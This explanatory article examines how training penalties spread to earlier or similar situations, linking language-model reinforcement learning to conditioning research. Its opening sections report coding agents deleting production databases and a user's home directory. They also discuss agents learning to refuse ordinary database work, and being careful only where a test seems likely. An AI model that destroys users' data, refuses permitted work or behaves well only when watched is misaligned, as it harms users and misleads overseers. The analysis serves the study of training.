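# When Penalizing an Outcome Teaches Avoidance of the Situations That Preceded It

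## What does it mean for a penalty to spread to earlier or similar situations?

In machine learning, a penalty is a negative training signal that a trainer attaches to an outcome so that the learner produces it less often. The learner may also come to avoid situations that preceded the outcome or only resemble it, even if the trainer didn't intend this. Psychologists have studied such effects in animals and people for about a century. These effects are now also relevant to language models, because developers train them partly with rewards and penalties.

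A coding agent is a language model that runs commands on a computer to do programming jobs. Suppose a user asks one to delete old test records. The agent reads the request, opens a configuration file and finds a password there. It then mistakenly connects to the production database, the live one that customers depend on, and deletes it. The trainer scores the whole attempt −1.

The training step is hypothetical, but agents have had accidents of this kind. On April 24, 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of the software company PocketOS with a single call to its cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's incident entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). In July 2025,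 Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the company Replit had wiped a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything.

After its −1, the agent could learn at least four different things:

- To stop the harmful act. It still does database work, but it checks which database it has connected to, makes a backup, or asks before deleting.
- To take an exit whenever databases come up. An exit is an action that ends or sidesteps a situation at little cost, such as refusing, abstaining, stopping early or choosing another task.
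- To avoid tasks that lead to databases. Given a choice of jobs it picks the one about page layout, or it no longer opens configuration files.
- To hold back only where a penalty seems likely. It is careful in anything that looks like a test and as reckless as before elsewhere.

Avoiding the tasks that lead to databases is *backward spread*, in which the penalty lowers the value or probability of earlier situations and decisions that led to the bad outcome. *Sideways spread* is a change of behavior in situations that resemble the penalized one but did not lead to it. An agent that refuses to count the rows in a read-only copy of a database, which it could not damage, shows sideways spread. The two often overlap, since a request that mentions databases both precedes the accident and resembles it. To distinguish them, a researcher would separately test an early step that looks nothing like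 database work, such as opening the configuration file, and a database job that played no part in the penalized attempts.

OpenAI has documented a reward's effect spreading to similar situations. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company traced its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins to a reward meant for one optional "Nerdy" personality. Training applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as goblin mentions rose under those instructions, they rose by nearly the same relative proportion without them. A penalty could plausibly spread across contexts in the same way, but this case doesn't show that it does.

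Psychologists call it *discrimination* when a learner withholds an act only where a cue signals that the act will bring a penalty. An agent that deletes scratch databases but spares production ones has learned what its trainer hoped, because deleting a scratch database is ordinary work. Discrimination becomes a problem when the cue predicts the penalty but not the harm, for instance when the agent is careful only if a grader seems to be reading its output.

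### Telling the four results apart

All four results lower the number of databases deleted in a test, so a researcher can't tell them apart by that count. The table shows how the agent's behavior would change after training if each result occurred on its own. A real agent could show a mixture.

| What the agent learned | Destructive commands in an obvious test | Harmless database jobs finished | Early steps and tasks that lead to databases | Destructive commands where no penalty seems likely |
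|---|---|---|---|---|
| To stop the harmful act | Fall | Unchanged | Unchanged | Fall |
| To take an exit when databases come up | Fall | Fall | Unchanged | Fall |
| To avoid tasks that lead there | Fall | Unchanged, once the agent has the job | Fall | Fall |
| To hold back where a penalty seems likely | Fall | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Developers already make some of these measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for those models, describes a test in which the agent must finish a task without overwriting data that the testers have put in its way. OpenAI reports one score for leaving the data alone and another for both leaving it alone and completing the task. An agent that had learned to quit would do well on the first score and badly on the second. The largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored slightly below its predecessor on the first and level with it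 on the second, so these results show no sign that it protects the data by giving up on the task.

Other tests cannot rule out this kind of avoidance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a later model, whose training penalized cheating and unauthorized actions. One test begins just after an automatic reviewer has blocked a command. The agent can end the task, look for a safer way, retry something similar or get around the reviewer, and only the last two count as failures. Astra never tried to bypass the reviewer, but an agent that ended every task immediately would have received the same score. In a set of simulated office tasks, the rate of destructive actions fell from 2.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.0% for Astra. Every task could be completed safely, so the test could distinguish an agent that works carefully from one that quits, but the published rates count unintended outcomes,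 not completed tasks. OpenAI does report that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors, which is evidence against a general drift toward refusal, though not about these office tasks in particular.

The last column of the table is the hardest to fill in. It requires pairs of tasks that differ only in the cue, such as a visible sign of monitoring, and the agent has to believe the cue. A failure after release is not enough, because it may be an ordinary mistake rather than a sign that the agent was careful only during testing. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 deleted some users' files despite its respectable test scores. According to OpenAI's explanation, reported by The Decoder, the model had full access and no protective sandbox, and it wiped the user's home directory by mistake when it tried to overwrite a variable pointing to a temporary directory.

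### The vocabulary of conditioning

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of learning that bear on the database case. In operant conditioning, an animal learns from the consequences of its own acts. A *punisher* is a consequence, such as a shock or a loss of points, that makes the act before it less frequent. In Pavlovian conditioning, the animal learns that one event signals another, regardless of what the animal does. A tone that reliably comes before a shock is neutral at first but comes to evoke a response, making it a *conditioned cue* (the standard term is "conditioned stimulus"). In second-order conditioning, another cue comes to evoke a response after being paired with the tone, even though it was never paired with the shock.

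The difference matters because either kind of learning can produce avoidance. A rat that stays away from a lever may have learned that pressing brings a shock, or the sight of the lever may have become aversive. Telling the two apart takes clever experiments, such as those with food that Lewon and Domjan (2026) describe in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*. When researchers lit up a key shortly before delivering grain, 68 of 70 pigeons came to peck the key, although pecking did nothing to produce the grain. In a follow-up, pecking cancelled the grain, yet all ten birds trained that way from the start learned to peck, and nine kept doing it. So a cue can draw behavior toward itself even when that behavior prevents the reward. Lewon and Domjan conclude that the two kinds of learning are inseparable and that operant procedures always contain Pavlovian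 relations.

*Extinction* is the weakening of a learned response when a cue keeps appearing without the event it used to signal, or when an act no longer has its old consequence. Therapists have long used similar exposure procedures to treat conditioned fears in children. Extinction requires exposure, so an animal that leaves at the first sight of the cue never learns that the shock has stopped. Similarly, an agent that exits at the first mention of a database never experiences the uneventful database jobs that might correct its avoidance.

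### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards. At each step the program is in a *state*, its current situation, and takes an *action*. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *value* of a state is the expected total of future rewards from that state, usually with later rewards discounted. If the only future reward is a penalty of −1 that is certain to arrive in two steps, and the discount is 0.9 per step, the present state is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × −1, or −0.81. A penalty can therefore lower the value of a state in which nothing bad has happened yet.

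Many methods for training language models don't use such a table of values. A *policy gradient* method lets the model act, scores the results, and then makes actions that did better than a baseline more likely and those that did worse less likely. For a language model, the state is the text so far and an action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A long answer, or a whole session of commands, is then a long chain of actions that may get only one score, at the end.

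Deciding which of those actions deserve the credit or blame is the problem of *credit assignment*, and the simplest solution is to credit or blame them all equally. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard setup for mathematics problems, in which a correct answer earns +1, an incorrect one earns −1, and every token in the answer receives the same number. For the coding agent, this method would discourage the harmless step of opening the configuration file along with the deletion. But every successful attempt that includes the same step would encourage it, so the net effect depends on how often opening the file leads to good or bad outcomes.

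An attempt can be penalized even if its total reward isn't negative, because what matters to the learner is how that reward compares with others. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a reward scheme for a mathematics problem in which the exact answer earns 1.0, a known near miss earns 0.6 and other attempts earn partial credit. An attempt that goes round in circles without reaching the answer loses 0.3, but the final reward cannot fall below zero. As Zhu and colleagues note, common algorithms shift the rewards so that each batch averages zero, and an attempt that scored slightly above zero can still come out negative. The reverse also holds, which matters a good deal for exits, because a refusal that scores 0 in a batch full of −1s is treated as a success.

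### How developers train language models, and why imitation is not penalty

A language model first learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Developers then usually apply *supervised fine-tuning*, which shows the model example answers and raises the probability of each token in them. Next, they train the model to score well on preferences or rewards. The score comes either from a reward model, which learns to predict how people or other models judge answers when comparing them, or from a program that checks the result directly. Many developers add a *KL anchor*, a term that penalizes the model for moving away from its starting behavior. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) The anchor resists every kind of spread, but only by pulling the model back toward its starting behavior, so if the model already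 refused too much, the anchor helps preserve that.

Suppose two trainers both want an agent to stop deleting databases. One fine-tunes the model on a few thousand polite refusals of database requests. The other lets the agent work and scores each deletion −1. Both might end up with an agent that refuses all database work, but only the second case could be an example of a penalty spreading, because the first involved no penalty. The first trainer taught the model to refuse, and it copied the refusals more broadly than intended, probably because the examples included no database requests that it should fulfil. The second trainer's penalty discouraged deletion without specifying what the agent should do instead.

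Zhu and colleagues worked out how rewards and penalties move probability between answers. Rewarding a sampled answer resembles supervised fine-tuning because it raises the probability of the tokens in that answer and lowers that of every alternative. Penalizing the answer lowers the probability of its tokens and redistributes the lost probability among the alternatives in proportion to how likely they already were. On this account, a penalized agent shifts mostly toward its next most likely behavior. That helps the trainer if the behavior is asking the user for confirmation, but if it is refusing, the agent will refuse more often even though the trainer never asked for refusals.

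Their experiment shows that penalties alone need not make a model give up. They trained two small models on 7,500 mathematics problems, using only the wrong answers, and the models improved at the first attempt. With up to 256 attempts per problem they still matched or beat the models they had started from. For one of the two, training only on correct answers also helped at the first attempt but left it worse than the starting model once it had more than eight tries, because its answers had become too alike. This is encouraging, with one large reservation. The checker asked only whether the answer was correct, so a refusal would have earned −1 like any other failure. There was no cheap exit to learn. (The "negative reinforcement" of the title means penalizing wrong answers. Psychologists use the phrase for something else, the strengthening of an act that removes something unpleasant, which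 is closer to what happens when an agent learns to take an exit.)

Fine-tuning can include penalties as well as imitation, and reinforcement learning can discourage a behavior by rewarding its absence. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples in a way that lowers the probability of confident wrong solutions. OpenAI used a reward to train a coding model not to destroy users' work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a simulated user made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and the agent received positive reinforcement if it did not revert them. Developers also mix the stages. In the goblin case, answers that the model produced during reinforcement learning were added to the examples for supervised fine-tuning. If the same happened with an agent's refusals, a penalty would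 have produced them and imitation would have strengthened them, and researchers could not tell from the finished model's behavior alone how much each contributed.

The words "punisher" and "aversive" come from work on animals and suggest pain or fear, which the argument here does not depend on. Unlike a shock given to a rat, a reward of −1 is a number in a calculation that changes a model's parameters, the many numerical weights that determine its output. A model in ordinary use may receive no reward at all. Saying that a model "avoids" databases means that training has made certain outputs less probable when databases come up, and a researcher can measure that without deciding whether the model feels anything. The animal experiments are useful because they suggest what to look for, such as avoidance that starts earlier than the punished act or persists after the punishment has stopped. Whether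 a language model does the same depends on its training method, and only experiments on models can settle it.

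## Do cues that come before a punished event become aversive to animals and people?

Animals can learn to fear a cue that has never been followed by a shock if it came before another cue they already fear. To demonstrate this, a researcher repeatedly plays a tone that ends with a shock until the rat freezes when it hears the tone. Later, the researcher turns on a light and follows it with the tone, without the shock. When the light then comes on alone, the rat freezes. This is called second-order conditioning. The cue paired with the shock (here the tone) is *cue 1*, and the cue paired only with cue 1 (the light) is *cue 2*.

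Freezing alone is weak evidence that pairing the light with the tone made rats fear the light, because a nervous rat might freeze at any light. Researchers therefore train other rats with the same cues but never present the light and the tone together. If those rats stay calm when the light comes on, the first group's fear must have come from the pairing. The comparison also distinguishes fear that spreads backward to earlier cues from fear that spreads sideways to similar ones, because the light becomes frightening by coming before the tone and need not resemble it.

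Ivan Pavlov described the effect in 1927. Researchers have since found it, or its close relative sensory preconditioning, in fruit flies, goldfish, pigeons, monkeys and people, according to Gostolupce, Lay and colleagues (2022) in *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning*. They give the example that a person bitten by a dog may afterwards avoid both dogs and parks where people walk them, although the bite happened somewhere else. The cues don't have to resemble each other, but resemblance helps; pigeons, for example, learn faster when cue 1 and cue 2 have the same shape.

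*Sensory preconditioning* uses the same pairings in the reverse order. The researcher first presents a light followed by a tone, while neither means anything to the rat, then pairs the tone with a shock, and finally tests the light. Rats can come to freeze at the light this way too. They had nothing to fear when they learned that the light precedes the tone, so they cannot have learned to fear the light then. Either the light later reminds the rat of the tone, and the tone of the shock, or the tone reminded the rat of the light during the shocks.

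### Experiments with rats and mice

According to Gostolupce and colleagues, four pairings of cue 2 with cue 1 are enough for second-order conditioning, and eight are enough for sensory preconditioning. In 1972 the psychologists Rizley and Rescorla compared the two procedures in rats, using footshocks. They extinguished the rats' fear of cue 1 by presenting it repeatedly without a shock, then tested cue 2. After sensory preconditioning, the rats' fear of cue 2 had fallen as well. After second-order conditioning it had not, even though cue 2 was connected to the shock only through cue 1, which no longer frightened them.

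MacPherson, Whittle and colleagues (2013), in *Temporal factors in the extinction of fear in inbred mouse strains*, tried to extinguish the fear of cue 2 itself, a white noise. They first gave mice three pairings of a tone with a footshock. The next day, some mice heard the noise immediately before the tone five times, without shock, while others heard only the noise. Freezing at the noise rose over the five pairings, but mice that heard the noise alone hardly froze. A day later, the researchers played the noise 16 times by itself. In one common laboratory strain, freezing fell over those 16 trials, although the next day these mice still froze more than mice that had never heard the two sounds together. In a second strain, which earlier work had found slow to lose its fears, freezing did not fall. Each group had only five to ten mice, but the differences between mice that had heard the sounds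 paired and those that had not were very large.

Whether an earlier cue becomes frightening also depends on its timing. Park, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Parabrachial Calca neurons mediate second-order conditioning*, paired a light with a shock ten times and then a tone with the light four times. Across three experiments with 15 mice, freezing at the tone averaged 66% of freezing at the light, and it faded faster once the researchers presented each cue alone. The tone became frightening when it ended half a second before the light, but not when the two came on together, when the light came first, or when 30 seconds separated them. Other researchers have obtained second-order conditioning with simultaneous cues, so these limits are not universal. The mice also froze less at a tone of a different pitch, so in this case the fear spread to the earlier cue but only a little to similar sounds.

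Freezing shows that cue 2 makes an animal expect something, but not whether the animal cares about cue 2 for its own sake. Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, tested this with sugar pellets instead of shocks. Their rats heard cue 2 followed by cue 1 a dozen times, either before or after learning that cue 1 brought sugar. The researchers then took away the food tray and gave the rats two levers. One lever turned on cue 2 for two seconds, and the other turned on a comparison sound that had never led to anything good. Psychologists call working for a cue in this way *conditioned reinforcement*, and usually take it as a sign that the cue has gained value of its own.

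After second-order conditioning, the rats pressed more for cue 2 than for the comparison sound, and about as much as they pressed for cue 1. After sensory preconditioning, they did not press more for cue 2 than for the comparison sound. But in a later test the preconditioned rats went to look for food when they heard cue 2, so they had learned what it led to. A cue seems to gain value of its own only if whatever it leads to already has value when the two are paired. An experiment with sugar cannot show whether the same holds for shocks, but if it does, animals should avoid cue 2 for its own sake only if they already feared cue 1 when the two were paired.

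### What an animal learns about cue 2

Psychologists have proposed three explanations for why a rat fears cue 2. The rat may connect cue 2 with the shock because cue 1 brings the shock to mind during the pairings. It may learn a chain in which cue 2 makes it think of cue 1, which makes it think of the shock. Or cue 2 may come to evoke fear directly, without reminding the rat of anything.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results when researchers weaken one part of what the rat has learned. They can extinguish cue 1, as Rizley and Rescorla did, or make the punisher less unpleasant, for instance by repeating a loud noise until the rat gets used to it.

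| What the rat has learned | Fear of cue 2 after extinction of cue 1 | Fear of cue 2 once the rat is used to the punisher |
|---|---|---|
| Cue 2 → punisher | Unchanged | Falls |
| Cue 2 → cue 1 → punisher | Falls | Falls |
| Cue 2 → fear | Unchanged | Unchanged |

In rats, second-order fear usually survives both treatments, which favors the last row. Holland and Rescorla found the same pattern with food in 1975. Other experiments by Holland suggest that cue 2 becomes linked to a general state, such as fear or the anticipation of food, rather than to the particular movements that cue 1 evokes. Rats tend to rear up at a light that signals food and to jerk their heads at a sound that signals food. When Holland used a light as cue 1 and a sound as cue 2, the rats mostly jerked their heads at the sound, so they had not simply transferred their rearing from the light to the sound.

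Park and colleagues may help explain this with recordings from a group of brainstem cells that respond to many kinds of pain and danger. Before training, neither the light nor the tone changed these cells' average activity. After the light had been paired with shocks, about 44% of the cells responded to it, and after second-order training about 41% responded to the tone. When the researchers suppressed the cells while the tone and light were presented together, the mice later showed less fear of the tone. So the light seems to trigger part of the same brain response as the shock, and the animal can then learn about the tone through this response. These findings fit either a direct link to the shock or a direct link to fear.

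The chain explanation holds under some conditions. When cue 1 and cue 2 come on together, or are of the same kind, extinguishing cue 1 often weakens the response to cue 2. Pigeons learned to peck at a white light for grain, and then at a blue light that preceded the white one. After extinction of the white light, they pecked less at the blue one. But according to *Cortical Contributions to Higher-Order Conditioning*, a review of related brain research, long exposure to cue 1 can produce a direct link between cue 2 and the response even when the cues come on together.

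There is less evidence from people, and it is more contradictory. Craddock, Wasserman and colleagues presented the cues one after the other in two experiments (*Associative structure of second-order conditioning in humans*, 2018). Extinguishing cue 1 reduced their participants' responses to cue 2, as the chain explanation predicts, although a rat's response to cue 2 usually survives when the cues are presented this way. But in a 2006 experiment by Jara and colleagues, participants learned that a chemical caused a disease and that the disease produced a substance in the blood. Extinguishing the link between the disease and the substance did not change how strongly they believed that the chemical caused the substance. Lee's review, *Second-Order Conditioning in Humans* (2021), finds evidence against all three explanations in the few human studies.

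The dispute matters in practice because if cue 2 evokes fear directly, treating the original fear will leave the fear of earlier cues in place. Lee's review applies this to phobias, suggesting that therapy aimed at the original source might not reduce fears that developed from it. For example, someone who had got over a fear of dogs could still feel uneasy in the park. By analogy, a learner may not return to the situations it has come to avoid when a trainer withdraws the penalty. The trainer might have to deal with those situations separately, and MacPherson's results with mice suggest that even this may work for only some learners.

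### Longer training can turn cue 2 into a safety signal

Second-order conditioning is limited because each time cue 2 comes before cue 1, the shock that the animal expects after cue 1 does not come. The animal could therefore learn that cue 2 means no shock will come this time. Psychologists call such a safety signal a *conditioned inhibitor*, and they create one on purpose with nearly the same procedure, in which a shock follows cue 1 when it comes alone but not when it comes with cue 2.

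Whether cue 2 comes to signal danger or safety depends largely on the amount of training. Gostolupce and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment that measured rats' fear by how much a cue interrupted their drinking. After 20 simultaneous pairings of cue 2 with cue 1, the rats leaned toward treating cue 2 as a safety signal. After 100 pairings, they did so even if cue 2 had come before cue 1. Rescorla suggested that second-order fear is an early phase that safety learning gradually overrides, but Holland and Rescorla also found signs that a cue can evoke fear and signal safety at the same time.

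This may be why the effect is hard to produce in people, who often work out the rule. Lee and Livesey (2012) asked participants to predict an outcome from combinations of cues. Participants who had only 1.5 seconds per training trial tended to judge that cue 2 made the outcome more likely, while those with unlimited time tended to judge, correctly, that it prevented the outcome. The hurried participants changed their minds once they had a summary of the evidence and time to think. This suggests that fearing cue 2 is a mistake if all that matters is whether a shock is coming.

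But this limit applies only when the punisher is missing from the pairings, and in ordinary life the punisher often follows the cues. The coding agent's path from the configuration file to the deletion, for example, ended in a score of −1. In some experiments, rats receive cue 2, then cue 1, then a shock, and they learn to fear cue 2 there as well. Nothing in that sequence teaches them that cue 2 means safety. But because cue 2 also precedes the shock, at a longer delay, researchers can't easily tell how much of the fear passed through cue 1. When Holland trained rats with food in such a sequence, they responded more to cue 2 than rats that received no food during the pairings, probably because they had connected cue 2 directly with the food.

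### From fear to avoidance

A rat that freezes at a light fears it but hasn't yet acted to avoid it. The classic explanation of how fear leads to avoidance is the psychologist Orval Mowrer's two-factor theory, which *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) describes and criticizes. The first factor is Pavlovian learning, in which the animal comes to fear a tone that accompanies a shock. The second is operant learning, in which the animal does something that ends the tone, such as jumping over a barrier, and the relief makes it more likely to do so again. On this theory, the animal is escaping the tone, and avoiding the shock is a by-product.

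Mowrer attributed the dog's jump to relief from fear, rather than to preventing the shock, because behaviorists of his time objected that a shock that never happens cannot cause anything. Relief from fear does happen, right after the jump. The theory also extends easily to second-order conditioning. If a light makes the animal afraid that the tone is coming, leaving when the light appears should also bring relief, and the animal should learn to leave before it hears the tone.

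The main problem for the theory is that avoidance can continue without fear. Solomon and colleagues taught dogs to jump a barrier at the sound of a buzzer that had come with shocks. They then switched off the shocks for good, which should have extinguished the fear, but the dogs went on jumping at the buzzer long afterward. Rats can also learn to prevent shocks that arrive at fixed intervals with no warning, which leaves them no obvious cue to fear or escape from. Defenders of the theory replied that the passage of time could itself serve as a cue. That may be right, but it makes the theory much harder to test.

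Krypotos and colleagues raise a different difficulty, which is that a tendency to avoid may not need the second factor. In one of their own experiments, participants saw one shape that always came with a shock and another that never did. The researchers then removed the electrodes and asked participants to make symbolic movements toward or away from the shapes. Participants were faster when they had to avoid the shape paired with shocks and approach the safe one than when they had to do the reverse. Moving away had never spared them a shock or made the shape disappear, so relief could not have taught them to do it. But this was only a difference in reaction times, and relief may still play a part in avoidance that takes more effort, such as staying out of a park.

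### Avoiding what leads to a feared cue

Findley and colleagues tested two-step avoidance directly in a 1966 experiment on two monkeys (abstract on Behaviorist Book Club's page *Second-order avoidance behavior in monkeys*). Each trial began with a colored light. When the light was red, a response earned food, and when it was green, a response prevented a shock. If the monkey let a blue light run, a red or green trial followed. The monkey could skip that trial by responding to turn off the blue light, which started a period in which responding earned nothing.

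When the blue light led only to green trials, the monkeys turned it off. When it sometimes led to food, they tended to leave it on, even if food trials were rare and waiting brought them more green trials over the day. Backward spread did occur, but a small chance of food outweighed it. The monkeys were good at preventing shocks in green trials, so they received about ten a day whatever the researchers changed. By turning off the blue light, they mostly avoided the green light and the work that came with it. The researchers took this as evidence that the green light had become aversive, but the monkeys may also have been avoiding extra work, and two animals are too few to settle the question.

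People similarly stay away from places where a feared thing is likely to appear. *Avoidance of learnt fear* (Wong, Wirth and Pittig, 2022) distinguishes this behavior from what people do to protect themselves once the feared thing is in front of them, and from generalization, the equivalent of sideways spread. Staying away from such places and generalization can look alike in an anxious person, which is one reason to study them separately.

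Clean experiments are rare because participants often learn a response that prevents the punisher during cue 1, such as pressing a button, and then repeat it during cue 2, which comes before cue 1. Researchers then can't tell whether participants are trying to avoid cue 1. To prevent this problem, Klein and colleagues (2021) let people respond only during cue 2. A response canceled both cue 1 and the punisher. Participants responded more often to cue 2 than to a safe cue, but some may still have been thinking ahead to the punisher.

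People will also give up a better chance of a reward to avoid a feared cue. Pittig and colleagues (2014) taught participants to fear one of two cues, then offered them two decks of cards. The deck with the better chance of a reward also showed the feared cue. Participants tended to choose the other deck, even though the cue was no longer paired with anything unpleasant. In a virtual museum, people with a fear of spiders were less likely than others to enter rooms with spider pictures, even when the painting they had to find was inside.

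The largest of these experiments on second-order avoidance comes from *Canonical phenomena in naturalistic avoidance learning*, virtual-reality work that Liu, Mancinelli and colleagues presented in 2025. Its three experiments, with 100 people each, used colored three-dimensional objects as cues and an uncomfortable sound as the punisher. Participants could move freely, and nobody told them how to avoid the sound. Before any sound was due, they stayed farther from second-order cues linked to the sound than from those linked to safety. This is good evidence that second-order conditioning affects where people choose to go, and not only how much they sweat or how they answer questions. But if participants had already learned to back away from the cue 1 objects, they may have carried the habit over to the cue 2 objects, which is the same ambiguity that Klein and colleagues tried to remove.

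It is less clear why people avoid such cues. Wong and colleagues consider the possibilities that people expect the punisher, that avoiding makes them feel safe, that they have come to dislike the cue, and that fear sets off an automatic tendency to withdraw. The reason affects how long avoidance lasts. If people avoid a cue because they expect the punisher, avoidance should fade as they learn that the punisher has stopped. In a 2020 experiment by Wong and Pittig, expectation and avoidance did decline together. Dislike tends to fade more slowly. In other experiments, participants went through extinction and then chose between two equally attractive rewards, one associated with a cue that had always been safe and the other with the cue they used to fear. They were still more likely to choose the reward associated with the safe cue.

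## Do punished animals avoid the act, the place or the punisher?

A rat that gets a shock for pressing a lever might learn only to stop pressing the lever, or it might also learn to avoid the box where the shocks happened or the person who puts it there. The behavior analyst Murray Sidman, who studied avoidance in the laboratory, thought that punishment normally produces this wider avoidance. He argued this in his 1989 book *Coercion and Its Fallout*, and more briefly in *Reflections on Behavior Analysis and Coercion* (1993).

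Sidman's central claim is that anything that signals punishment becomes a punisher itself (a *conditioned punisher*). As he put it, "Anyone who uses shock becomes a shock." If teachers punish children for not learning, the children come to dislike the teachers, the school and learning itself, and as adults they avoid further training. Managers who threaten their workers lose more of them than managers who offer promotions and time off.

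Another of Sidman's examples is closer to backward spread. He described the Babylonian Code of Hammurabi, under which a physician whose patient lost an eye or a leg would lose the same. He granted that this may have made physicians more careful, but he was certain that many very ill patients went untreated because nobody would take the risk. The penalty was for failed treatment, and physicians avoided it by turning patients down. They could have done this without fearing sick people, because they could work out which patients were likely to get them punished.

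These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it. Sidman offered them as extrapolations from laboratory research and gave no figures on school dropouts, staff turnover or Babylonian patients.

### How well the evidence supports Sidman

*Punishment and its putative fallout* (Fontes and Shahan, 2021) reviews the evidence for five of Sidman's concerns about punishment: that it suppresses behavior only temporarily, creates conditioned punishers, increases escape and avoidance, causes aggression, and leads people to retaliate against whoever uses it to control them. Fontes and Shahan considered these concerns reasonable but found no strong evidence that the effects are necessarily ubiquitous, long-lasting or specific to punishment.

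The claim that punishment suppresses behavior only temporarily apparently began with a 1938 experiment by B. F. Skinner, according to *A critical assessment of Murray Sidman's approach to coercion* (Rocha and Hunziker, 2021). Skinner stopped rewarding rats, then punished only their first few responses. By the end of two sessions, they had responded as often as rats that he never punished. When Boe and Church repeated the experiment in 1967 with better controls, the suppression lasted. Other experiments showed that its duration depends on how strong the punisher is relative to the reward, how soon punishment follows the act, and whether the animal can get the reward in another way.

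Rocha and Hunziker also cite experiments in which schedules of reward alone led to aggression, or led subjects to take breaks from the chance to earn more. So a learner that leaves or attacks is not necessarily reacting to punishment. Unpleasant consequences also often control behavior without causing either reaction. Perone (2003) gives the example of people buttoning their coats when the temperature drops.

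Sidman has better support on escape. In *Motivational Aspects of Escape from Punishment*, Azrin and colleagues (1965) let subjects move from a situation where responding for food was also punished to one where it wasn't. The more intense the punishment, the more often they left, even when leaving meant less food, and they would work for the chance to leave. They left even at intensities that only mildly reduced the punished response when escape was unavailable. A researcher who offered no exit would therefore have concluded that the punishment had little effect. However, the subjects were leaving for a place where they could make the same response safely, not giving up the activity.

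The dispute still has practical consequences. *Contingent Electric Skin Shock*, which defends using shocks to treat dangerous behavior, cites Fontes and Shahan against critics who rely on Sidman. This stretches Fontes and Shahan's conclusion, because a lack of strong evidence that side effects are inevitable doesn't show that a particular treatment has none. They also asked for more research on when side effects occur.

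### Separating the act from the place

A rat that presses a lever less after shocks may be avoiding the act, or it may be afraid of the whole box. *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* (Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally, 2018) describes how researchers tell these apart. They give the rat a second lever that also produces food but never a shock. If the rat presses only the punished lever less, it has learned about that act. If it presses both less, it is probably afraid, and rats that stop pressing the safe lever also tend to freeze. In a stricter version, the rat can push a single bar left or right, and researchers punish only one direction. Fear of the bar or of its corner of the box would reduce both movements.

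At first, rats usually become afraid of the box as well as suppressing the punished act. The suppression then grows, while the fear fades because a rat that has stopped pressing spends time in the box without being shocked. An experiment that ends early could find broad avoidance that would have narrowed with more training. But a rat that could leave the box, as the subjects of Azrin and colleagues could, might stay afraid of it.

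Suppression can also be narrower than a trainer would like. When researchers reward rats for pressing in one box and then punish them for it in another, the rats learn to avoid pressing in the box where they were punished. They start pressing again when researchers return them to the first box or put them in a third, where nobody has ever punished them.

### Signals of punishment

In 1952 the psychologist James Dinsmoor reported that rats could learn to press less for food while a signal of punishment was on and to keep pressing when it was off. This discrimination is the opposite of the wide avoidance that Sidman expected.

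Punishing a behavior under one signal can even increase it where it isn't punished. Brethower and Reynolds (1962) found this and called it a facilitative effect of punishment on unpunished behavior, though the usual name is *behavioral contrast*. Lattal's *Punishment contrast during free-operant avoidance* (1972) reported a similar result. Subjects responded less in the part of the session where researchers punished responding and more in the part where they did not. So if a trainer penalizes an act in only one setting, the drop there may overstate the benefit, which is a reason to watch for models that act differently when tested.

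But low responding under a signal such as a light doesn't prove that the animal is using the signal. It may hold back as soon as the light comes on, or it may respond as usual, get a shock, and only then stop until the light changes. The average rate of responding could be equally low in both cases, but in the second the shock, rather than the light, makes the animal stop.

*Stimulus Control of Punishment Effects* (Doughty, Doughty and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 67 experiments with this question in mind. Only five clearly showed that the signal controlled behavior, and another seven clearly showed that the punisher did. The other 55 were ambiguous, usually because the researchers punished every response without recording what happened before the first punisher, or did not compare the results with those from punishers delivered regardless of what the subject did.

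Two of the clearer experiments, both with pigeons, had opposite results. In 1975 Weisman gave shocks for every peck at a green key with a white line on it, but not for pecks at a plain green key. He then showed the line without shocks. The birds pecked slowly at first, but soon pecked at high rates. When he gave shocks for pecking the plain green key instead, they slowed down only after the first shock. In 1956 Azrin punished pecking intermittently under an orange light. His birds soon stopped pecking whenever the light was orange, and still did not peck under it for several sessions after the shocks ended. When the shocks came regardless of pecking, the birds pecked only slightly less under the light, so fear of the light could explain only a small part of the effect.

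Doughty and colleagues conclude that it is premature to assume, as Sidman did, that a signal of punishment automatically becomes a punisher. None of the five clear cases involved people, and all 11 experiments on treating problem behavior were ambiguous, so none could show whether a parent or therapist becomes aversive. The same ambiguity weakens the case for discrimination, because about 20 of the ambiguous experiments, including Brethower and Reynolds's, would have counted as control by the signal if they had included a comparison with response-independent punishers.

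Researchers have also suspected that the shock acts as a signal. In 1944 Estes found that rats stopped responding sooner if he added shocks when the food ended, but responded more again when the shocks stopped. One explanation is that the rats had learned that shocks mean no food. Shahan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment*. Two groups of rats first worked for food while receiving shocks, and a third group worked for food without shocks. The researchers then took away the food and turned the shocks on and off in different orders. For the third group, the shocks began just as the food stopped, so they were a good signal that responding no longer produced food. The shocks seemed to work partly as a signal only in this group. All the other changes in responding looked like direct reactions to the start or end of something unpleasant.

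This result means that an animal may resume an act after punishment stops without having learned to tell safe periods from dangerous ones. The result is about shocks as signals, and doesn't overturn what researchers have found with lights and keys.

### People who know the cue but not the cause

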